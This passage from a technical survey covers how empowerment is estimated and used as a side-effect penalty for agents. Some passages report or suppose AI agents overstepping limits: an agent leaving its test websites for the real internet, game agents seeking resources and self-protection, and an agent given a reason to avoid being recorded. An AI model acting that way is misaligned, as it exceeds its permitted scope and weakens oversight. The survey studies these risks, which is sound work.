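Every term in $\hat{I}$ can be computed from the agent's own experience. The true mutual information does not depend on the decoder $q$, so any change to the decoder that raises the bound shrinks the gap between the two by the same amount. Training the decoder is ordinary supervised learning, in which the network learns to give higher probability to the actions the agent took.

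The bound equals the mutual information when the decoder matches the posterior for every outcome that occurs. Empowerment is the mutual information under the best possible source. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that the estimate equals empowerment only if the source is also the best one. In general, $\hat{I} \le I \le \mathcal{E}(s)$.

Take again the light switch that misfires 10% of the time, which gives the agent 0.53 bits of empowerment. With both settings equally likely, $H(A|s)$ is 1 bit, and if the lamp is on, the probability that the agent chose "on" is 90%. Suppose the decoder puts that probability at only 70%. The bound is then $1 + 0.9\log_2 0.7 + 0.1\log_2 0.3$, or 0.36 bits. The missing 0.17 bits are the KL divergence. Other decoders give these values:

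| Probability the decoder gives to the likelier setting | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 70% | 0.36 bits |
| 90% (correct) | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.32 bits |
| 99.99% | −0.33 bits |

An overconfident decoder can give a worse bound than one that has learned nothing. The bound can be negative, although mutual information never is, and Barber and Agakov omitted a few negative values from one of their plots.

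Dropping the decoder instead gives an upper bound. Since $H(A|S',s)$ cannot be negative for a discrete action, the mutual information is at most $H(A|s)$. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this upper bound to decide which text an assistant should write on a person's behalf, because computing the bound requires only a prediction of what the person would write next. The bound would measure side effects poorly. If someone cuts the wire to a lamp, the agent can still flip the switch as unpredictably as before, so the upper bound stays at 1 bit while empowerment falls to 0.

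### Why the action is easier to predict

One could also train a network to predict the outcome and estimate $H(S'|s) - H(S'|A,s)$, but Belikov explains why this is usually harder. In a gridworld, only one action leads from a cell to the cell on its left, so the decoder has one correct answer. The agent can move from that starting cell to any of four cells, so a model of outcomes has to spread its probability over all four. A simple network that outputs one bell curve would centre it between the possible outcomes, perhaps at a point the agent can never reach. With images, the model would have to assign a probability to every picture the agent might see.

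The agent can also estimate the lower bound without calculating transition probabilities. These probabilities affect only how often each outcome appears in the average, so the agent can estimate the average by acting and recording what happens.

Long action sequences make the decoder's task harder. In Belikov's example, an agent takes two steps, with two possible actions at each. It sees 0 until the end, when it sees 0 if its two actions were the same and 1 if they differed. Neither action has a visible effect alone, but together they control 1 bit. If the agent chooses at random, the sequence has 2 bits of uncertainty. A decoder that predicts the two actions separately can do no better than 50% for each, so its bound is $2 - 2 = 0$ bits. A decoder that predicts the first action and then uses it to predict the second always gets the second right, so its bound is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit. Mohamed and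 Rezende's decoder also predicts the actions one at a time, using the previous action for each prediction.

### Learning by acting

The decoder is only half of the method, because the agent also has to find a good source. For a fixed decoder, Mohamed and Rezende show that the best source is

$$\omega^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad u(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\ln q(a|s',s)\big]$$

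Here $u$ is the average log probability that the decoder gives to $a$ after the agent carries it out. The source therefore gives higher probability to sequences that the agent can recognise from their outcomes. The parameter $\beta$ limits the entropy of the source, which could otherwise grow without bound when actions are continuous. With $\beta = 1$, the objective is the lower bound.

The estimate of empowerment is then $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s)$, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). But $Z(s)$ is a sum over every action sequence, so computing it would require the enumeration that the method is meant to avoid. Mohamed and Rezende replace the source with a network $h(a|s)$ that the agent can sample from directly, and train another network, $\psi(s)$, to approximate $\ln Z(s)$. Their training loop runs as follows.

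1. Take the current image and compress it into a state $s$ with a convolutional network, the standard type for images.
2. Draw an action sequence $a$ from $h(a|s)$.
3. Carry it out, and compress the resulting image into $s'$.
4. Adjust the decoder so that it gives a higher probability to $a$, given $s$ and $s'$.
5. Adjust $h$ and $\psi$ to reduce the squared error $\big(\beta \ln q(a|s',s) - \ln h(a|s) - \psi(s)\big)^2$.
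6. Adjust the image network using the errors from steps 4 and 5, and repeat until the networks settle.

After training, one pass through $\psi$ gives an empowerment estimate, $\psi(s)/\beta$, for any image. The amount of computation grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. Although $\psi$ approximates a lower bound, it is a fitted approximation, so its output can be too high or too low.

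Mohamed and Rezende first tested the method in rooms with at most 400 states, where they could also compute the exact values. They used a horizon of five steps and gave the networks images of 20 by 20 pixels. The estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values: in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped one, and near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, the line fitted to estimated against exact values had a slope of 1 and lay 0.08 nats too low, with an $R^2$ of 0.90. The estimates were accurate enough for the agent to choose where to go, because it only had to find the peak. For a penalty, which depends on differences between states, the scatter around the line matters too.

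They then tested worlds too large for the exact calculation. Empowerment was low around a fixed box and high around movable ones. In a room with a locked door, it was highest near the key until the agent picked the key up, then near the door. In a maze filling with lava, the agent walled off a corridor and survived, although it was not rewarded for surviving. In a continuous 3D simulation, it learned to keep away from a predator that would have sent it to a random location. The behaviour in these worlds was sensible, but there was no exact value to compare the estimates with.

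Mohamed and Rezende stress that their method does not need a model of the environment. The empowerment estimate doesn't need one, but their agent chose actions by comparing the expected empowerment of the states that each action would lead to. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) objects that such planning implies a forward model. Learning without a model also has a drawback when the aim is to avoid side effects. The agent draws action sequences from the source and carries them out in the real environment, so it may have to break vases to learn how breaking them affects its options.

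### Learning inside a model

In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) test actions inside a model of the environment. The model must be differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in the action would change the next state. If no such model exists, they train one on recorded observations and actions.

The algorithm uses two policies. The acting policy $\pi$ generates a simulated trajectory. At each state $z$ along it, the source policy $\omega$ draws one test action $u$, the model predicts the next state $z'$, and the algorithm computes $\ln q(u|z',z) - \ln\omega(u|z)$, a one-sample estimate of the lower bound. Training then adjusts the decoder $q$ and the source $\omega$ together to raise the bound, and adjusts $\pi$ to visit states where it is high.

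A differentiable model improves the search for a source. Karl and colleagues point out that without gradients through the environment, the source can directly raise the bound only by becoming more random, which is why Mohamed and Rezende had to limit its entropy. With the model, gradients can be used to calculate how a change in the action alters the outcome, and therefore how easily the decoder can recover the action. Training can then shift the source towards actions with more distinctive results.

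The finished policy needs no further empowerment calculations, so it can run in real time. Karl and colleagues tested it on four problems:

- A pendulum swung upright and stayed there, as it had with the earlier methods.
- A ball in a box kept to the middle, away from walls that would absorb some of its movements.
- Four balls, each with its own policy and 40 laser distance readings, avoided the walls and one another.
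- A two-legged robot learned to balance, because after a fall it could move its legs but do little else.

The four balls also stayed closer together than balls moving at random. Karl and colleagues attribute this partly to the balls' sensors, whose distance readings change more when another ball is near. The balls had gained empowerment by moving to where their sensors were more sensitive. A penalty based on the same estimate could apply when an agent walks away from an object it had left intact.

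Most of these experiments used one-step empowerment, added up over the trajectory. Repeating the ball experiment with ten-step empowerment and the pendulum experiment with five-step empowerment produced similar behaviour. But adding up one-step values can miss control that depends on several actions together. In Belikov's two-step world, the one-step values are all zero, although the agent controls 1 bit. Many uses of an undamaged object also depend on several actions, such as picking up a key and later opening a door with it.

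### Picking the true action out of a batch

A decoder has to output a complete probability distribution over actions, which is awkward when the actions are long pieces of text or the positions of many joints. InfoNCE, a contrastive method that van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, only requires a classifier to recognise the true action among decoys.

Suppose the agent took action $a_1$ in state $s$ and ended up in $s'$. The method adds $N-1$ decoys, $a_2, \ldots, a_N$, drawn from the same source at the same state. A network $f$ scores how well each action fits the outcome, and training reduces the loss

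$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{2^{f(s,a_1,s')}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} 2^{f(s,a_j,s')}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that the classifier gives to the true action. (Most papers use natural logarithms and powers of $e$.) The lower bound, which *CLIPO* (2026) also uses in training language models, is

$$I(A;S'|s) \ge \log_2 N - L$$

If a classifier cannot distinguish between eight candidate actions, it gives each a probability of 1/8, so the loss is 3 bits and the estimate is 0. If the classifier gives the true action a probability of 1/2 every time, the loss is 1 bit and the estimate is 2 bits. With eight candidates, the estimate cannot exceed 3 bits, however much control the agent has.

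The decoys have to come from the same starting state. Many programs save effort by taking them from the other examples in a training batch, which began elsewhere. Belikov shows that the classifier then measures a different quantity:

$$I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'|S)$$

An agent locked in one of a thousand sealed cells has zero empowerment, because nothing it does has any effect. But if the decoys come from other cells, the classifier can find the true example by matching the starting cell to the final one, and the estimate will be high. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, correct for this in one of the methods they test by training a second classifier on the starting state alone and subtracting its score. Contrastive estimates also work with language-model agents, as in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language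 Model Agents* (2025), which compares its results with values computed by counting transitions.

### The search that remains

Empowerment already needs no list of goals, and these methods remove most of the remaining enumeration. They sample outcomes instead of summing over states, and sample action sequences instead of listing them all. One network then covers every starting state.

The remaining step is to maximise over sources. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that this problem is concave in the exact calculation, so it has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. This guarantee does not hold with neural networks. Suppose a switch has three reliable positions, but the source never selects the third. The decoder can identify the other two perfectly, and the bound will then equal the mutual information, 1 bit, although the true empowerment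 is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Training can make the omission worse, because if the decoder is bad at recognising a rare action, the source will choose that action less often, leaving the decoder fewer examples to learn from.

An agent busy with a task is unlikely to try all its options. According to *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026), standard empowerment controllers therefore use one action distribution for probing and another for acting. An estimate based only on the agent's ordinary behaviour measures its effective empowerment. Garg and colleagues say that most scalable estimators measure this, and that it can be a very weak lower bound on the agent's maximum empowerment.

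Their own method tries to find the maximum from recorded data alone. It trains 50 skills to lead to futures that are as distinguishable as possible, and uses the recorded transitions to learn where each skill would lead. In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" could push a ball. The estimate was highest around the ball, fell sharply when the ant kicked it away, and rose again as the ant caught up with it. This is close to what a side-effect measure should detect. But in another test, the estimate fell when a robot arm lifted a block, because the arm had to keep its gripper closed to hold it. Nothing had broken, and the estimate recovered when the arm put the block down.

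The estimate can change greatly with the search for skills, even when the agent's options stay the same. To keep the skills realistic, Garg and colleagues penalise them for departing from the recorded behaviour. In one dataset, the ant nearly always dribbled the ball when near it. With a weak penalty, the estimate peaked at the ball. With a penalty ten times stronger, all the skills produced dribbling there, so they could no longer be told apart, and the estimate had a hole where the peak had been.

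Garg and colleagues also adapted four older estimators, designed for live interaction, to recorded data. One based on the Barber-Agakov bound gave its maximum value almost everywhere. Of two contrastive estimators, one captured only broad trends and the other failed. The fourth estimator produced values with almost no upper limit. The researchers judged the maps by eye because they could not compute the true values. They also used their own estimate as a bonus to guide exploration in nine combinations of task and dataset, choosing the weight of the bonus separately for each. It helped a standard learning agent in five combinations and made little difference in the others.

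Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested whether high-empowerment states are useful starting points for tasks that have not yet been specified. They calculated empowerment exactly in small gridworlds, so their results do not depend on the quality of a learned bound. They first trained agents to seek empowerment, then trained them to reach particular goals. To avoid choosing a single horizon, they summed empowerment over every horizon $k$, weighted by $\lambda^k$, and called the result discounted empowerment. Performance depended heavily on the horizon when they used only one, but with discounted empowerment it was largely insensitive to $\lambda$.

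The benefit depended on the learning algorithm. Agents using REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts the policy directly, learned new goals faster after pre-training, including in a world where moves did not always have the intended result. Agents using DQN, which learns the value of each action, also reached better final performance. PPO, a more stable relative of REINFORCE, showed no clear improvement. These results support the idea that empowerment tracks options that are useful for many goals, at least in navigation, although the environments contained no objects that the agents could damage. Schneider and colleagues expect larger gains in more complex environments, but leave estimating empowerment there to future work.

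## Estimates in large environments: learned skills and agent transcripts

Two recent studies estimate empowerment in environments where nobody can calculate it exactly. One measures an agent's options by the skills it has learned, using agents that play a simplified version of Minecraft and control simulated robots. The other uses transcripts of language-model agents browsing websites and using software tools, and estimates how much each action influenced what came later.

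### From action sequences to skills

Many action sequences end in the same state, so *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) has the agent choose between skills, called options, instead of action sequences. Each skill includes a rule for when to stop.

Suppose an agent has three skills. The first always leads to one state, and the other two always lead to another. The agent effectively has two options, because the second and third skills have the same result. The mutual information between skill and result is 0.92 bits if the agent chooses among the three skills with equal probability, and 1 bit if it chooses the first skill half the time.

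Any set of skills gives a lower bound on potential empowerment. For a code $z$, a starting state $s_0$ and a final state $s_f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(z|s_0,s_f)}{p(z)}\right] \;\le\; I(Z;S_f|s_0) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the code and $q$ is a decoder that guesses the code from the two states. The first inequality is the Barber-Agakov bound, with a code in place of the action. The second holds because potential empowerment is the maximum over all sets of skills, so no particular set can exceed it.

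With 30 equally likely skills, a decoder that always identifies the right one gives a bound of $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits. If it can only narrow the choice to three skills each time, the bound is $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, the same as for ten skills that it always identifies correctly.

To train the skills, the agent draws a code, follows the policy for that code until it stops, and adjusts the decoder to recognise the code from where the agent ended up. The quantity inside the average is also the agent's reward, so each skill learns to end up where the others do not. In a grid where random pushes sometimes moved the agent, 30 skills each learned to go to a different area.

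Because skills can react to what happens, the estimate is closed-loop, which makes a large difference in noisy environments. In a grid of 25 by 25 cells divided into four rooms, Gregor and colleagues found that reactive policies gave the agent the equivalent of 46 distinguishable states after 25 steps, while fixed (open-loop) action sequences gave it fewer than 5. In another grid, some cells allowed only horizontal moves and others only vertical ones, a wrong move sent the agent to a trap, and moves sometimes failed. An agent that observed its position could cross this area safely, but open-loop empowerment there was low and fell as the sequences got longer.

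Learned skills also leave out changes that the agent does not control. In one test, the agent saw images of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower the value of either digit, while the environment chose the handwriting at random. There were 3.6 billion possible images but only 100 pairs of digits. The agent's estimated empowerment corresponded to 99.5 states.

A test with movable blocks is closer to the side-effect problem. In a room of 6 by 6 cells with three blocks, the agent first learned to move itself around and only later to push the blocks. As it learned, its estimated empowerment rose to the equivalent of about 1,200 states. The same options had been available from the start, so an estimate made early in training would not have reflected the loss of a block. Gregor and colleagues wanted empowerment to cover only what the agent can learn to do, because the agent cannot benefit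 from other options.

### Making skill learning work

The digit and block results, and the comparison with fixed sequences, came from a second version of the algorithm, which uses the actions themselves as the code. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) shows that randomness in the environment biases this version's reward, so training can settle on a worse set of skills. The first version worked with simple linear functions but failed when Gregor and colleagues replaced these with neural networks. They suspected the reward was too noisy and changed too much as the decoder learned.

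It also discouraged exploration. When a skill reaches a new state, the decoder probably predicts the wrong code because it has not been trained on that state. The agent receives a low reward and learns to avoid the state, even though it might have added to the agent's options. According to *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), later methods had more success in continuous control after they gave all skills equal probability instead of learning how often to choose each one. In principle, this loses nothing, because a policy with a continuous range of codes can assign more of them to the same behaviour, as Ji and colleagues show in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. In the example with three skills, half of the codes could lead to the first state.

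The agent also needs a lot of experience. To judge one set of skills from one state, it has to carry out many of the skills and see where they lead. To find the best set, it has to do this for many sets, and then repeat the search from every state of interest. An earlier method, Skillset Empowerment, compares potentially thousands of candidate policies, each with a small change to one parameter. It fits the decoder to each candidate, which gives a tighter bound than the methods before it but requires a simulator.

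*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) replaces the simulator with a model that predicts only a compact summary of the outcome. Its measure counts how many different actions the skills produce, then subtracts a penalty for actions that have different predicted summaries but lead to the same state. For example, turning a disconnected switch on and turning it off are different actions, but the penalty cancels the difference. In the paper's tests, which included random environments and high-dimensional observations, the method learned about as many skills as Skillset Empowerment did with a simulator.

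METRA, one of the strongest skill-learning methods, replaced mutual information with another measure of dependence. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that mutual information can still largely explain its success. METRA learns its representation of states by approximately maximising a contrastive lower bound on mutual information, much like InfoNCE. It then rewards the skills with only part of that bound, leaving out a term that discourages exploration. Zheng and colleagues' simpler method, contrastive successor features, uses the same principle and performed comparably to METRA on six continuous control tasks. But because the reward leaves out that term, its total is no longer a lower bound on any quantity measured in bits.

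### Skills Estimate Empowerment

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues adapt this method to estimate empowerment at many states. Their algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains one policy to carry out skills and another to find states where the agent has many skills to choose from.

A code $z$ is a direction, such as a point on a circle. A network $\phi$ turns each state into a point in the same space. The classifier then scores how far the agent has moved in the direction of the code:

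$$f(s_0,s_+,z) = \frac{1}{0.1}\; z^\top\big(\phi(s_+)-\phi(s_0)\big)$$

Here $s_+$ is a later state, a random number of steps ahead. Subtracting a normaliser, which averages over all the codes the agent might have drawn, turns the score into information:

$$\log\frac{q(z|s_0,s_+)}{p(z)} = f(s_0,s_+,z) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde z}\left[e^{f(s_0,s_+,\tilde z)}\right]$$

Suppose the codes are directions in a plane, and a skill moves the agent's point by 1 in the direction of its code. The score is 10 and the normaliser is 7.94, so the information is the difference, 2.06 nats, or about 3 bits. If the point does not move, the score, the normaliser and the information are all 0.

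The agent receives this information as a reward at each step of a skill. The discounted average of the rewards is the skill's value, $V(s_0;s_0,z)$, where the first $s_0$ is the current state and the second is the state in which the skill began. Averaging over skills gives the bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[V(s_0;s_0,z)\big] \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)$$

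A network learns to predict the values, so the agent can estimate its empowerment in a state without trying every skill there. Training repeats these steps:

1. The option-seeking policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps of an episode.
2. The agent draws a random code and follows that skill for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps for the robots and up to 900 in the game.
3. The classifier learns to recognise codes from recent skill runs.
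4. The skills, and the network that predicts their values, learn from the classifier's scores.
5. The option-seeking policy learns to reach states with high estimates. Each estimate is the average predicted value of eight random skills.

The handover from one policy to the other means that the agent practises skills in the places where it needs estimates.

Ji and colleagues had to deal with the normaliser, which METRA omits. SEE starts training without it so that the skills explore, phases it in gradually after 30% of training, and applies it in full from 80% onwards so that the final values estimate a lower bound. SEE calculates the normaliser from 1,024 codes, including the true one, so, as with InfoNCE, the final estimate has a ceiling, which here is 10 bits.

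The paper proves that alternately refitting the classifier and improving the skills never reduces the mutual information from a given starting state. The proof assumes a perfect classifier and exact improvements, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge don't hold with neural networks. In the robot tasks, they relabel old experience with whichever code fits it best. Relabeling makes training more efficient but introduces bias and makes some skills collapse into one another.

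### Tests in a game and with simulated robots

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and has to eat, drink and sleep. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing what it can see and what it has, and chooses among 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or building a furnace. SEE's agents get no reward for these, but after a billion steps they consistently unlocked 7 to 8 per episode. The best earlier method that explored without external rewards unlocked about 5.5. The SEE results come from five training runs, with 128 new worlds for each evaluation.

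The comparison is not entirely even. Ji and colleagues took the figure of 5.5 from another paper. In Craftax, SEE copies states the agent has reached and tries new skills from the copies, which is possible only in a simulator. These trials add 0.9 steps for every step in the official count. The listed settings give the full training run as 2 billion steps.

The other three tests used simulated robots. In Ant, a four-legged robot shares a closed arena with a ball. AntSoccer uses the same arena, but only the ball's position counts towards empowerment. In BuilderBench, a gripper can move three cubes in the corner of a play area. The two ant tasks ran for 500 million steps and BuilderBench for 100 million, with five training runs each.

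| Test | What counted towards empowerment | What the option-seeking policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 state variables | Walk to the centre of the arena and stay there |
| AntSoccer | The ball's two coordinates | Go to the ball |
| BuilderBench | The positions of the three cubes | Move behind the cubes and stay there |
| Craftax-Classic | The 12 items in the inventory | Gather materials and make tools |

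The skills then used these positions. The ant moved away from the centre in different directions or kicked the ball around, and the gripper knocked the cubes in different directions.

Ji and colleagues compared SEE on the robot tasks with Latent-GCE and with Mohamed and Rezende's method. Both of these methods estimate open-loop empowerment, Latent-GCE for sequences of 100 steps and Mohamed and Rezende's method for sequences of 30. In Ant, the agents using these two methods barely moved. In AntSoccer, neither agent reliably approached the ball, and when the Latent-GCE agent did reach it, it sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the ball has fewer places to go. In BuilderBench, both agents disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them.

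The comparison with Latent-GCE is more convincing than the one with Mohamed and Rezende's method. Ji and colleagues' version of Latent-GCE found the right states in two simpler tests, a pendulum and a ball in a box. Their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method failed both of those tests and was also unstable in the larger ones, where it had only three training runs. No complete public code was available for either method.

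The agents in Craftax also showed behaviour that researchers had long expected from empowerment. They collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table, and used it to make tools. They learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, since dying would leave them with no options. Early in training they enclosed themselves with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house. Agents rewarded only for surviving did not learn the more complex crafting. The same tendency to protect itself and acquire resources could make an empowerment-seeking agent dangerous outside a game.

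During an episode, the estimates rose while the option-seeking policy was in control and fell once a skill began. Ji and colleagues describe this as gathering empowerment and then spending it. In Craftax, for example, wood can be made into several things until the agent uses it, so the estimate can fall because the agent has used a resource for its intended purpose.

These tests show that learned skills can produce useful estimates in environments far too large for exact calculation. The accuracy of the estimates is unknown because nobody can calculate the true values. Ji and colleagues instead judged the method by where its agents went and what they achieved.

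### High estimates without useful behaviour

They had good reason to check the behaviour separately. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that in a continuous world any number of distinct skills can fit into an arbitrarily small region of states. For example, if a robot can hold its hand at any of 1,024 points within a millimetre, and can distinguish those points with its sensors, it has 10 bits of control without touching anything.

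On the robot tasks, SEE adds random noise to the states while training the classifier, so the classifier cannot rely on differences smaller than the noise. The form of the classifier also helps, because it only measures movement in the direction of a code. To test this, Ji and colleagues replaced it with a more flexible classifier that could combine the two states in any way. In Ant, the estimates were higher than with the standard method, but the ant covered less ground and ended up farther from the centre. In AntSoccer, the skills barely moved the ball, which reached only 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 under the standard method.

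Another test concerned the starting state. By the definition of empowerment, the classifier should compare the state in which a skill began with a later one. In the robot tasks, SEE instead compares states from any two moments during a skill. This gives more varied training examples, but the earlier state may already reveal the skill's code. For example, if an ant is halfway to the left wall, its position already suggests which skill it is following, so the classifier measures more than the ant's control over what happens next.

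With a classifier that followed the definition strictly, the agents still approached the ball in AntSoccer and the cubes in BuilderBench. But in Ant, which has 42 variables, the classifier and the skills came to rely on tiny perturbations, so the mutual information was high although the ant hardly moved. In Craftax, the strict version worked best. With the looser one, the estimates collapsed even while the agents were unlocking many achievements.

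Ji and colleagues also trained both policies from the normal starting state, with no handover between them. The agents still learned skills from the start, but the option-seeking policy no longer reliably reached the centre in Ant or the cubes in BuilderBench.

In Craftax, agents explored more without the normaliser, unlocking more than 9 achievements, but the resulting values were no longer estimates of empowerment. With the full normaliser from the beginning, agents unlocked far fewer achievements, and the estimates were also lower. Each variant had three training runs, compared with five for the standard method.

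### Choosing which variables count

Ant and AntSoccer differ mainly in which state variables Ji and colleagues counted towards empowerment. When they counted all 42, the ant could gain empowerment without touching the ball, and it went to the centre of the arena. When they counted only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball. The policies received the full state in both cases, and only the classifier's input changed.

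In Craftax, Ji and colleagues counted the inventory but left out health, hunger and thirst. They did not want the agent to seek precise control over its own condition, which would include skills for damaging its health. Their choice made sense for the game, but it depended on knowing what mattered in the game.

For side effects, this brings back part of the problem that empowerment was meant to avoid. Empowerment doesn't require a list of goals or penalties, but someone still has to decide what to count. The ant's tiny movements show that counting everything is not a safe default.

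### Estimates from an agent's transcripts

SEE requires an agent to practise skills millions of times, which is impractical for a language-model agent working on real websites. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner) introduces EELMA, a method that instead uses records of what agents have already done. It takes three pieces of text from a transcript: an observation $o$, the action $a$ that followed, and an observation $o_*$ from a random number of steps later. It does not use the task's goal or reward.

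The method estimates a form of effective empowerment, the average mutual information between an action and a later state, given the current state. If an agent always clicks the same button on a page, its effective empowerment there is zero, even if the button has a large effect. The agents in the study pursued many different goals, which gave them reasons to act differently.

EELMA first uses a pretrained language model to convert each text into a list of numbers. It then trains two scores with InfoNCE. One measures how well the current observation predicts the later one, and the other measures how well the observation and the action predict it together. The estimate is the average difference:

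$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[g(o,a)^\top h(o_*) - g(o)^\top h(o_*)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(o_*|o,a)}{p(o_*|o)}\right]$$

where $g$ and $h$ are neural networks. Suppose that agents on a shop's front page later reach the order history 10% of the time, but 80% of the time if they click "My account". If an agent clicks it and reaches the order history, the difference for that example is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. The two scores have separate errors, which may not cancel out, so the result can be too high or too low. It can even be negative.

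Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a gridworld with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also estimate empowerment by counting transitions. The two sets of estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets ranked the states in the same order.

They then had a language model reword the observations, so that the same position might appear as "the agent is at (1,2)" or "located at x=1, y=2". Counting failed because it treated each wording as a new state, with typical errors of 0.30 bits in the gridworld and 0.44 in the puzzle. EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits. But in another comparison, EELMA's average estimate for the reworded puzzle was only 0.03 bits, when the true average was about 0.30, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 0.13 bits.

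When Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the definition of empowerment and the observed transitions, its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high, so asking a language model for an estimate is no substitute for computing one.

The estimates depend on the agent as well as the environment. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, although the games were unchanged. This is an advantage for Song and colleagues, who want to measure an agent's ability. It would be a problem for a side-effect measure, because editing a prompt should not count as a loss of options.

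### Websites and customer service

The larger tests used WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four of them: a code-hosting site, a discussion forum, an online shop and the shop's administration pages. These models are far behind today's best, and the three from OpenAI completed 5% to 17% of the tasks, depending on the site.

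On three of the sites, agents with higher empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, each based on only four models. In the shop there was no clear relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best of the simpler measures based on how varied an agent's behaviour was.

Song and colleagues offer explanations for the exceptions. In the shop, agents could find the right pages but had trouble reasoning about prices, so more control over the site did not help. On the forum, Qwen had high empowerment but performed poorly. In about 40% of its runs, it left the copied site for outside addresses, including the real Reddit. The estimate was misleading as a measure of ability, but it reflected Qwen's access to many more pages, and a safety monitor should notice when an agent leaves its test environment.

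A more serious failure occurred on $\tau$-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In its airline tasks, larger Qwen models had both higher empowerment estimates and higher rewards. In the retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller models had the higher estimates. They invented invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. EELMA counted these messages as different outcomes, so the smaller models seemed to have a lot of control.

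EELMA requires much less computation than learning skills. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor, and for WebArena it added about 5% to the cost of running the agents. The estimates stabilized with about half the transcripts. But the method needs many transcripts from similar situations and can only account for actions that agents have tried.

### A login and a deletion

The experiment closest to a safety application tested whether EELMA could pick out important moments. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so an agent had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory it never succeeded, and neither did GPT-4o-mini.

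EELMA's average empowerment estimate was 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. EELMA received no information that logging in was important. Song and colleagues suggest that such estimates could help detect agents that acquire more access than people intended.

Neither the SEE nor the EELMA experiments tested whether an agent avoids side effects. SEE rewards agents for gaining options, and its tests did not measure what the agents damaged in the process. The login experiment also tested for a gain. An agent that deletes all the shop's orders has a large influence on what happens next, so EELMA could also give that action a high score. Detecting the loss would require comparing what the agent could do before and after the deletion.

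## Turning empowerment into a side-effect penalty

An estimate of empowerment affects an agent's behaviour only when it is part of the reward. There are four simple ways to include it. As before, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state and $\beta$ is the weight.

| Design | What the agent receives at each step |
|---|---|
| Level penalty | $r - \beta\,\mathcal{E}(s_{t+1})$ |
| Level bonus | $r + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(s_{t+1})$ |
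| Loss penalty | $r - \beta\,\max\big(\mathcal{E}(s'_{t+1}) - \mathcal{E}(s_{t+1}),\, 0\big)$ |
| Change penalty | $r - \beta\,\big\lvert \mathcal{E}(s'_{t+1}) - \mathcal{E}(s_{t+1})\big\rvert$ |

These designs give an agent very different incentives. In the ten-square room, the robot has 4.3 bits of empowerment. It loses one bit if it breaks the vase and all 4.3 if someone switches it off.

### Penalising the level

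In 2016, Amodei and colleagues discussed the level penalty as a way to keep an agent out of positions where it could easily cause side effects, even if it had no plan to. For example, a cleaning robot should not bring a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. The bucket increases what the robot could do to the room, so the robot would be penalized for carrying it in, even before anything got wet.

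However, they thought the idea would not work as it stood, partly because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment rather than how much it affects. Suppose an agent's only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. The agent has at most 1 bit of empowerment, since mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the actions. An agent with separate switches for a lamp and a radio has 2 bits, so it would receive twice the penalty.

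This objection also applies to the designs that use a baseline. If nobody can restore the power, the agent loses its one bit when it presses the button, just as it does when it breaks a vase. If a second press restores the power, the agent still has two options during the blackout, so there is no loss to penalise.

The opposite error occurs when someone in the room writes down everything the agent does. Each sequence of actions then produces different notes, so the agent has the maximum possible empowerment even though it has affected only a notebook. A level penalty would give the agent a reason to avoid being recorded, which a safety measure should not do. A baseline comparison would show no loss to penalise, for the same reason as with an agent that senses every action it has taken.

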